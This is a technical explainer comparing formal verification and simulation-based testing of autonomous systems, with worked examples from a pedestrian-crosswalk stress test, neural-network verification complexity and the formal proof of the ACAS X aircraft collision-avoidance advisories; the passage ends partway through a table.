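# Formal verification and approximate testing of complex autonomous systems: what each guarantees and what it costs

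## Autonomous systems, safety properties and the kinds of evidence about them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Examples include self-driving cars and aircraft software that detects other aircraft nearby and advises the pilot to climb or descend. Mistakes by these systems can kill people, so developers and regulators want evidence about their behaviour before anyone relies on them. Trials on real roads and in real airspace supply some of this evidence, but they rarely produce the dangerous situations that matter most. Much of the work therefore uses models, which may be mathematical descriptions of the system or simulators that run its actual software in an artificial world.

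Two families of methods work on these models. Formal verification proves mathematically, or checks exhaustively, that a model meets a safety requirement in every case the model allows, but the computation required usually grows steeply with the number of variables. Approximate testing runs a simulator on a fraction of the cases, chosen by a search algorithm or a sampling scheme. It can handle large simulators, but finding no failure does not show that there is none. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches both within one framework, and the two families share most of their definitions.

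### The set-up

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes every safety validation problem using the same few components. The system under test is the controller or vehicle whose safety is in question. The environment is everything else, including the road, the weather and other people. At each time step, the system observes the environment and acts, and a disturbance occurs. A disturbance is anything in the environment that can vary and affect the outcome, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's decision to change lanes.

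Write x for the whole sequence of disturbances and s for the sequence of states that results, which is the run. The survey holds the system and the environment fixed, so the disturbances alone decide what happens:

s = f(x)

In practice, f is usually a simulator. The last part is a safety property ψ, which defines precisely what must never happen. A run s either satisfies ψ, written s ∈ ψ, or violates it, written s ∉ ψ.

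Engineers often write ψ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, because a computer can then evaluate a run without ambiguity. For two aircraft with horizontal separation d_h and vertical separation d_v, in feet, the survey gives the formula

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

It means that at all times (□) it is not the case (¬) that both separations are below their limits. A run that breaks this rule contains a near mid-air collision, and a single failing run is enough to disprove a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination. A finite run cannot disprove it, because the car might still arrive later.

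### A car and a pedestrian

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a small example in which one car approaches a crosswalk on an otherwise empty neighbourhood road while one pedestrian crosses. In the version in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.20 metres per second, and the pedestrian starts 2 metres away, walking at 1 metre per second. If the car never brakes, it reaches the crosswalk in about 3.1 seconds. The car's controller is a modified car-following rule that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind.

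Six variables describe the physical scene. Four give the pedestrian's position and velocity in two dimensions, and two give the car's position and speed along its lane. The full state also includes the car software's running estimate of where the pedestrian is. Each step has six disturbance values, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A run lasts up to 100 steps, so it can have up to 600 disturbance values. A second pedestrian would double that to 1,200.

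The dimension of a problem, which is its number of variables, can therefore be 6 or 600 for the same quiet street, depending on whether one counts the variables in a single state or the disturbances over a whole run.

The example also needs a disturbance model, p(x), which gives the relative likelihood of each sequence. Koren and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so the most likely behaviour is for the pedestrian to hold course and the sensor to make no error. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour also depends on where the car is and whether the pedestrian has noticed it.

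Koren and colleagues used the absence of any collision as their safety property, which turned out to be too broad. In two of their three scenarios, the search returned runs in which the pedestrian was to blame, which gave the designer no hint about how to improve the car. The third scenario exposed a real fault in the controller, which ignores pedestrians until they step off the kerb and then has little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, though that requires a formal definition of responsibility. A proof would have the same problem, since it can only establish the property as specified.

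### Three questions about failure and one about safety

The survey by Corso and colleagues sets out three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure: among all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability: compute P_fail, the probability that f(x) ∉ ψ when x comes at random from p.

Verification asks for something else. Let X be the set of disturbance sequences that the model allows. The task is to show that

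f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in X.

Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* that verification and falsification are logically complementary, since a property holds exactly when no falsifying x exists. In practice they differ greatly, because a single run that violates the property completes a falsification, while no number of passing runs completes a verification over a continuous range.

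The result of verification depends heavily on X. The bell-shaped model of the pedestrian puts no upper limit on acceleration, and a pedestrian who can accelerate without limit can always reach the car. Verification over that X immediately returns "unsafe", which is not useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about an oncoming driver who swerves into one's lane at the last moment. One remedy is to restrict X, for instance by capping how fast a pedestrian can change speed, and to prove safety under that restriction. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the usual practice in formal methods of writing a specification of the environment to make such assumptions explicit. The other remedy is to leave X wide and ask which failures are likely.

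The second and third tasks both depend on p, and their answers are easy to confuse. In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failing run. It does not give a useful upper bound on P_fail. For example, if runs are discrete and there are a million distinct failing runs, each with a probability of one in a billion, then P_fail is one in a thousand. The bound on individual runs also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the method can converge to a local optimum.

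### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if its answer "safe" is always true of the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "safe" or "unsafe". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly these definitions, but it also requires a complete method's "violated" to be correct and lists finishing in finite time as a separate property.

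Many useful methods are sound but incomplete, usually because they over-approximate. Such a method computes a set that is simpler than the exact reachable set (all the states the system can get to) but certain to contain it. For the crosswalk, this might be a rectangle around every position the pedestrian could occupy at a given step. If the car never touches the rectangle, it never touches the pedestrian, so a verdict of "safe" is correct. If the car touches a corner of the rectangle, the pedestrian may be unable to reach that corner, so a reported violation may be wrong.

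Authors define soundness and completeness differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a method complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. A search for failures that answers "true" when it finds none is complete by that definition, because a safe system has no failures to find. It is also unsound, because it gives the same answer for an unsafe system whose failures it missed. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, requiring genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. Lee and colleagues use "completeness" to mean coverage of the entire model, that is, the ability to prove that no violation exists. Automated theorem proving offers completeness in that sense, although they note that a failed proof attempt leaves the question open. A prover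 that can leave the question open is incomplete by Liu and colleagues' definition.

Soundness also applies only to the model, and a deployed neural network can depart from its mathematical description. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the machine, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A simulator that runs the deployed software on the deployed hardware avoids this gap, but its model of the outside world can still be wrong.

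### White-box and black-box methods

White-box methods use the internals of the system, such as its equations, source code or network weights. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Formal verification is nearly always white-box, because reasoning about all cases at once requires a description of how the system handles them. Corso and colleagues mention model-checking techniques that work on some black boxes, but complete coverage may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

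Some systems are black boxes because they are too complicated to reason about. Engineers can read every weight of a large neural network, for example, and still have to test it from outside. Other systems are black boxes because somebody is hiding the internals. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) stress-tests a ship's collision-avoidance software in a simulator designed to combine compiled models from different suppliers, who can keep their algorithms secret. The search for failures then has to work from partial observations of the simulated world.

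### Conventional simulation and guided search

Most simulation testing uses no search algorithm. It takes three main forms, all of which check a finite set of cases. Kapinski and colleagues observe that when inputs vary continuously, this leaves the system "almost everywhere, untested" no matter how many tests one runs.

In the first form, an expert writes scenarios by hand, such as a pedestrian stepping out when the car is 20 metres away. These scenarios draw on experience of real accidents but cover only situations somebody thought of. With guided search, the engineer still chooses the starting situation and the disturbance model, while the algorithm determines what the pedestrian and the sensors do at every step.

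A parameter sweep varies a few numbers systematically. For example, ten walking speeds, ten starting distances and ten car speeds make 1,000 runs. Latin hypercube sampling and Sobol sequences spread a limited number of runs more evenly than a plain grid does. In an ordinary sweep, the engineer chooses all the runs before the first one starts, and the number of runs stays manageable only when there are few parameters. A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and it can vary all 600 disturbance values.

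Monte Carlo simulation draws x at random from p, the model of normal operation. It is the only one of the three forms that directly estimates how often the system fails. When failures are rare, almost every run ends without one, so the estimate requires a very large number of runs. Guided search deliberately favours dangerous runs, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate P_fail. Importance sampling also favours dangerous runs, but it recovers an estimate by weighting each run by how likely it is under p relative to how likely the method is to draw it.

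A cost function guides the search by giving each run a score that falls as the run gets closer to failure. For the crosswalk, the score can be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. An ordinary test log records passes at half a metre and five metres alike as "no collision", but the first has a lower score, so the search looks further there. Adaptive stress testing, the method in the crosswalk study, also rewards likely disturbances and so steers towards likely failures. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common falsification methods usually cover only a limited portion of the possible failures, so fixing the ones such a search finds may leave others in place.

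### What each answer supports

Test results are hardest to interpret when no failure has been found. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage that help testers decide when to stop. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested point. A small value means that the tests left no large gaps, but a failure can still lie in a small one, and dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists as an open problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when testing has found no failure. Random draws are more useful here than guided search, because standard statistics can turn a series of passing draws into an upper limit on P_fail.

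| Answer | Typical source | What one can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Sound formal verification | No run that the model allows violates the property | Whether the model, the limits on disturbances and the property fit the real system |
| Counterexample | Guided search, conventional simulation, many verification tools | The model can fail, and engineers have a specific run to study | Whether the real system fails the same way, how often, and what other failures exist |
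| Probability estimate | Monte Carlo simulation, importance sampling | P_fail lies within a stated range at a stated confidence, if the disturbance model is right | Whether the disturbance model is right, above all for rare events |
| Nothing found | Guided search, conventional simulation | The runs tried all passed; if they were random draws from p, P_fail is also below a stated limit at a stated confidence | Whether some untried run fails |

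## Why checking every case becomes expensive

A proof has to cover every run that the model allows. The work required therefore depends on how many cases the model contains and how many of them a method can check together.

### Counting the cases

Because a continuous variable has infinitely many values, many methods divide its range into intervals. Dividing each of d variables into k intervals gives a grid of k^d cells. Six variables describe the physical scene at the crosswalk, and 100 intervals for each give 100⁶, or 10¹², cells. If the car software's estimate of the pedestrian adds four more variables, the count rises to 10²⁰. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the count by 2^d, which is 64 for six variables.

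The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem researchers call the curse of dimensionality. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates the size of a grid with 101 points per variable. The grid has 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four, and more than 10¹² for six. Storing a single number at each point of the six-variable grid takes several terabytes of memory. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, one for position and one for velocity, so an arm with three joints has at least six.

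The number of possible runs grows in a similar way. With b possible disturbances at each of T steps, there are b^T runs. Two choices at each of the crosswalk's 100 steps give 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. If each of the six disturbance values can be low, zero or high, there are 3⁶ = 729 choices per step and about 10²⁸⁶ runs.

A checker can avoid listing all of these runs because two runs that reach the same state at the same step have the same possible futures. It can visit each cell once per step and try every disturbance there, which takes roughly T × k^d × b operations. That number grows only in proportion to the length of the run, but still exponentially with the number of variables. For the crosswalk, it is 100 × 10¹² × 729, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take more than two years at a billion per second.

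Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but n neurons have up to 2^n patterns.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network of three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

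max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0)

Three neurons have eight patterns, but the second and third neurons are never on together, so only four occur apart from ties. Checking those four proves that the output always equals the larger input. Bollig also gives a second network with the same layout and different weights. Its output is slightly above the larger input for 3 and 2 (3.049) and for 4 and 9 (9.026), but below it for 4 and 93 (92.79). A tester who tried only the first two pairs would miss the downward error and might conclude that the network always slightly overestimates the maximum.

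Real networks have far more patterns. One neural network in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive neurons. Most of these never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^(h·d) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n neurons each. The ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is still far too many to list, so practical verifiers bound each neuron's range and split into cases only where the bounds leave doubt.

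### State explosion in model checking

Model checking treats a system as a graph in which each node is a state and each arrow is a possible step. The checker follows arrows from the starting states to see whether any path leads to a violation. If the graph is finite, the search always gives a definite answer, in time roughly proportional to the number of states and arrows.

Checking every case is difficult because the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables or components, which is called the state explosion problem. Each yes/no variable doubles the number of states, so a controller with 40 of them has 2⁴⁰ states, about as many as the crosswalk grid has cells. Ten components with 16 states each also have 2⁴⁰ combinations.

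Symbolic model checkers reduce the computation needed by using logical formulas to describe whole sets of states. The formula "the brake is on", for example, covers half of all the combinations. Bounded model checkers write "a violation occurs within T steps" as one logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the system is safe for T steps, though it might still fail later.

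To use model checking on continuous motion, engineers first build a finite abstraction, a graph in which each cell of the state space is a node with an arrow to every cell the system could enter next. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) reports an attempt to do this directly for a system with six variables, using a coarse grid. After 3,064 seconds, the only states proved to reach the goal were those already in it.

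### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory that finds the states from which a disturbance can force a failure. For each state, it computes a value V, the smallest safety margin that will occur if the controller acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. For the crosswalk, the margin could be the distance between car and pedestrian minus the distance that counts as a collision. States with a negative V are unsafe.

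The usual algorithm works backwards in time on a grid. At the final time, V at each grid point is the margin there. The algorithm then moves back one small time step, updates every point from the values around it, and repeats until it has covered the whole period.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the cost of a version for systems that switch between N modes of behaviour. With M grid points for each of n continuous variables, a time horizon T and a time step δ, the cost grows as

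T · N² · M^n / δ

Doubling the horizon doubles the work and doubling the number of modes quadruples it, but each extra continuous variable multiplies it by M.

Chen and Tomlin's *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) says such problems become intractable at about five dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still puts the practical limit at five or six. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes an attempt to compute V in six dimensions for a small test vehicle. The researchers used a coarser grid than they wanted, but the computation still took more than 115 hours and produced a 2.4-gigabyte table. At eight bytes per value, that is about 26 points per variable on an even grid. In simulation, a controller that used the table crashed before finishing three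 laps because interpolating between such widely spaced points was too imprecise.

A grid only approximates the value function V, so a positive value at a grid point proves nothing about nearby states unless someone also bounds the error. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, and Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026) report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. A learned V can also be wrong in places, so it needs a separate check before it can count as a proof.

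### Limits from theory

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with jumps between modes, as when a car switches from cruising to braking. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether a system reaches a given set of states. This is because a hybrid system can simulate a computer, using a real-valued variable to store an unlimited string of digits and mode switches to carry out a program's instructions. An algorithm that decided reachability for every hybrid system could therefore decide whether any given program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

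No method can therefore be both sound and complete for all hybrid systems, though many individual systems can still be verified. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes the limitations of different tools. Some accept only simple motion, such as constant rates of change. Others handle nonlinear motion but lose precision over long periods. Provers that work with symbolic formulas avoid both limitations but usually need an expert to guide the proof.

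ReLU networks without memory are easier to verify in principle, because a checker can always go through the finite list of on/off patterns, but this can take a long time. Suppose the safety property consists of linear inequalities. Given an on/off pattern, a computer can quickly check whether any input produces both that pattern and a violation, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Problems that are both in NP and NP-hard are called NP-complete.

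Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it on 3 December 2026 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow points out that even if no fast algorithm exists, SAT solvers may work well on the problems people care about. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of each size, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

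### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be, so theorists often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "x or y or z", where any variable may be negated. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

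In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted it. An internal Claude model found the core of one algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, also with a Lean proof. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, it is

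2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis.

The gain appears only for enormous formulas. With base-2 logarithms and C set to 1, the factor that multiplies n is 1.06 for 300 variables, which is no saving, and 0.97 for a million. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own parameters, that the algorithm is an exhaustive search when a formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

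The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the support for many lower bounds, including one about neural networks. Froese and colleagues had shown that, if the hypothesis holds, listing all the linear pieces of a ReLU network is essentially the best possible way to verify it. That argument no longer works, but its conclusion may still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The proof that the problem is NP-hard did not use the hypothesis, so the problem is still NP-complete.

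None of this gives engineers a faster verifier. Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records a new condition at each dead end so that the solver does not repeat the mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat this method. The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

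### Over-approximation, false alarms and refinement

Over-approximations, such as the rectangle around the pedestrian's possible positions, reduce the computation by handling many cases together. Describing a six-dimensional box takes only 12 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each variable, whereas the grid has 10¹² cells.

A box can grow much larger than the set of reachable states it encloses. Suppose the exact reachable set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step and keeps its size. The smallest upright square around the turned one has sides √2 times as long. If the method treats everything in that upright square as reachable, turns it, and encloses it again, the sides are 32 times too long after ten steps. The enlarged square may contain an unsafe state that the real system never reaches, and the tool raises a false alarm.

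Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a rough model and adds detail only as needed to rule out false alarms. For example, suppose a driverless shuttle and a pedestrian share a crossing with a signal. Each is either waiting or on the crossing. The signal lets one of them go at a time and changes only when the crossing is empty. The shuttle also has a trip counter with 1,000 possible values, so the system has 2 × 2 × 2 × 1,000 = 8,000 states. The safety property is that the shuttle and the pedestrian are never on the crossing together.

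1. The first abstraction ignores the signal and the counter, which leaves four groups of 2,000 states each. A group can move to another if any state in it can.
2. The checker finds a path to a collision. The shuttle enters the crossing, and then the pedestrian enters too. The second move seems possible because the group "shuttle on the crossing, pedestrian waiting" includes states in which the signal favours the pedestrian.
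3. The tool replays this path on the full model, and it fails. The shuttle can enter only when the signal favours the shuttle, and the signal cannot change until the shuttle has left. The alarm was false.
4. The tool splits the groups according to the signal, which makes eight. Starting from an empty crossing, the system can now reach only four of them, and none of the four contains a collision. This proves that the full model is safe.

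The trip counter didn't affect the result, so the checker examined eight groups instead of 8,000 states. If the signal could have changed while the shuttle was crossing, the replay in step 3 would have succeeded and the tool would have reported a real counterexample.

In a finite model, refinement may continue until the abstraction is as detailed as the original, and in a continuous model it may never finish. Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that current algorithms either build small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

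Abate prefers certificates, which avoid the finite graph altogether. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties guarantee safety. For example, take a car x metres from the crosswalk at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a, and let

B = x − v²/(2a)

B is the distance left to the crosswalk minus the distance the car needs to stop. While the car brakes, both distances shrink at the car's speed, v, so B stays the same. If B is positive when braking starts, the car stops before the crosswalk. For a car 35 metres away, travelling at 11.20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, B is about 19.3 metres. The same short argument covers every starting distance and speed for which B is positive.

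Finding such a function for a complicated system is hard. Abate trains a neural network on sample states, then uses a logic solver to check the network's properties against the full model. If the check fails, training continues.

### Structure can matter more than dimension

The braking example is easy to check because its equations are simple, and very large systems can be easy for the same reason. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) analysed a system with one billion real-valued variables. In an affine system, each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant or input term. The effects of different starting values add up, so a few simulations can determine the behaviour of a whole range of starting states. The method checks safety at specific time steps using linear programming,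 a standard technique for problems made of linear inequalities, and needs no grid.

Size still causes difficulties, because the direct approach uses a matrix, the matrix exponential, to turn starting states into later ones. With a billion variables, this matrix could have 10¹⁸ entries. Bak and colleagues compute only the parts that affect the safety property. They also use the fact that in many large systems each variable depends directly on only a few others. They describe the billion-variable result as an extreme case that requires "sufficient problem structure". A car with a ReLU network in its controller usually lacks that structure, because the equations change whenever a neuron switches on or off.

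Some systems split into independent parts. Chen and Tomlin reconstruct the exact reachable set of such a system from the reachable sets of its parts. Two parts with three variables each need two grids of 10⁶ cells, whereas the combined system needs one grid of 10¹² cells. The crosswalk does not split this way because the car brakes in response to the pedestrian.

In other systems, many of the variables carry the same information. Reed and colleagues studied a robot with 26 variables, two for its position and 24 for its distance from surrounding obstacles. The distances depend on the position, so two dimensions are enough to describe the robot's situation. They trained a neural network to compress the 26 variables into two and built the finite abstraction in the compressed space. Building it took about 6,200 seconds on average, and they verified about 48 per cent of that space. Their guarantee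 is statistical, with a stated confidence of at least 99.99 per cent, and assumes the learned model of the robot's motion meets certain smoothness conditions.

### The labour of modelling and proof

Checking every case takes human work as well as computing time. Someone has to write the model and the safety property, and for symbolic proofs an expert has usually had to guide the prover through each step.

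AI systems have started to take over the work of proving. Kabra and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The language model proposes a proof and KeYmaera X checks it. If the check fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. A mistake by the model cannot produce a false proof, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps.

The five test problems included a train with air brakes and a coolant system for a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full list of earlier attempts, and all five when it worked from summaries. Each success came within eight runs and a total budget of $24 for the language model. A human expert had taken three days to prove the coolant case.

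One of the proofs concerns a forest department that must keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels but can add animals only at unpredictable times. The proof uses a balance point at which neither population changes. If the department restores that balance each time it can act, both populations stay above their minimums however long the next gap lasts. The proof takes 49 lines and holds for unlimited time, whereas the corresponding benchmark in a 2025 competition for verification tools covered only 3.64 units of time.

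These results show a large reduction in the work needed to prove properties of compact models of physical systems. They provide less evidence about the work of modelling, because people wrote the models and chose the properties in all five cases, and the study did not measure how long that took. The three-day figure is anecdotal and comes from one problem.

Software proofs involve a similar division of work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prove that part of a compiler is correct. They gave it general guidance and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the formal proof. But a compiler is easier to model than a car because its input and output languages can have exact mathematical definitions. For a car, someone still has to estimate how hard the brakes grip on a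 wet road and how suddenly a pedestrian might turn, and a proof checker cannot check those estimates.

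## A proof about an aircraft collision avoidance system

ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot how to avoid them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing it to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft already carried. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues analysed run 13, a development version of the airliner system, ACAS Xa. They worked closely with the development team, and the FAA sponsored the research.

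### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS follows many hand-written rules, which assume that pilots respond in a standard way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other aircraft, but its rules did not allow that.

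ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of scores, computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a penalty for each outcome. The penalty is very high for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and low for an alert.

The computation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. At each earlier step, the expected cost of an action is the cost of alerting, if any, plus the probability-weighted average cost of the states that might follow. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backwards over a grid, but it assumes the worst disturbance instead of averaging over likely ones.

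Suppose an NMAC carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If staying silent leads to an NMAC with probability 0.002 and advising a climb reduces that to 0.0005, the expected penalty is 2 for silence and 1.5 for the climb, so the climb is better. If both probabilities are halved, the expected penalty is 1 for silence and 1.25 for the climb, so silence scores better in the table even though the climb is safer. The designers wanted this trade-off because pilots stop trusting a system that alerts too often.

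In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the scores, interpolating between the nearest table entries. It then adjusts the scores for things the table leaves out, such as closeness to the ground. It can issue 16 advisories, all about vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". If no action is needed, it outputs "clear of conflict".

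### Deriving the safe region for an advisory

No system can prevent every NMAC, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same height may already be too close to manoeuvre in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory is certain to avoid an NMAC.

Suppose an aircraft is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climbs at least that fast. If the pilot does the minimum, the aircraft's path is a parabola followed by a straight line. Every other compliant path is on or above this one.

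Let v be the aircraft's present climb rate, u the advised rate and a the minimum acceleration. For an intruder in level flight, the least height the aircraft can have gained after t seconds is

y(t) = vt + at²/2, until the aircraft reaches the rate u

y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, c the speed at which that distance shrinks, and h the intruder's height above the aircraft's starting altitude, all in feet and seconds. In a head-on encounter, the climb is safe if, for every t ≥ 0,

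|r − ct| > 500 or h < y(t) − 100

At each moment, then, either the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below.

This formula is awkward to compute with because it refers to infinitely many values of t. General algorithms exist for removing such a "for every", but they were too slow here. The researchers instead traced the edge of the safe region by hand. An NMAC zone seen from the side is a rectangle around the aircraft, and as it moves along the minimum path, its lower corners and lower side draw the boundary. When the aircraft is already level or climbing and the intruder is far enough away, the tightest moment comes when the horizontal distance first falls to 500 feet. The condition then becomes

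h < u(r − 500)/c − (u − v)²/(2a) − 100

For example, suppose an aircraft and an intruder are both flying level, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The right-hand side is 486 − 39 − 100, so the climb is safe if the intruder is less than about 347 feet above the aircraft. This check takes a few multiplications and one comparison, and it covers every compliant climb for all future time.

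Real encounters are rarely exactly head-on, but they reduce to the head-on case if both aircraft fly straight. Suppose the intruder's path relative to the aircraft passes 300 feet to one side. The horizontal distance is then below 500 feet only while the intruder is within √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet of the closest point on that path, so the same formulas work with 400 in place of 500. If the path passes more than 500 feet to the side, no NMAC is possible.

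### Proving that safe regions prevent an NMAC

The second step was to prove that this geometric reasoning is correct. The researchers wrote a model of the encounter for KeYmaera, the predecessor of the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It repeats the following loop any number of times:

1. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or picks a new one for which the intruder is in the safe region.
2. The pilot picks any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory.
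3. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time, as long as the pilot keeps complying.

The theorem is that if the intruder starts in the safe region of the first advisory, no execution of this loop contains an NMAC. It covers infinitely many flight paths and any sequence of advisories that pass the test. Distances, accelerations and delays are symbols in the formulas, so the proof does not depend on particular values for them.

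Another version allows for a delay before the pilot responds. During the delay, the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way, at up to a third of gravitational acceleration in the 2015 analysis. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe if some advisory issued one second later would still be safe.

KeYmaera also checked that the formula with "for every t" and the explicit one are equivalent. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that they needed both because the first is easier to reason about and the second is easier to compute. They first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit formula, which was much harder. Most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic, in problems with as many as 18 variables, enough for the prover to finish.

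### Comparing the regions with the table

So far nothing in the proof depends on what ACAS X actually advises. The third step was to take each point of the score table, find the advisory with the best score, and test whether the intruder was in that advisory's safe region. Seven quantities define a point:

| Quantity | Values | Range |
|---|---|---|
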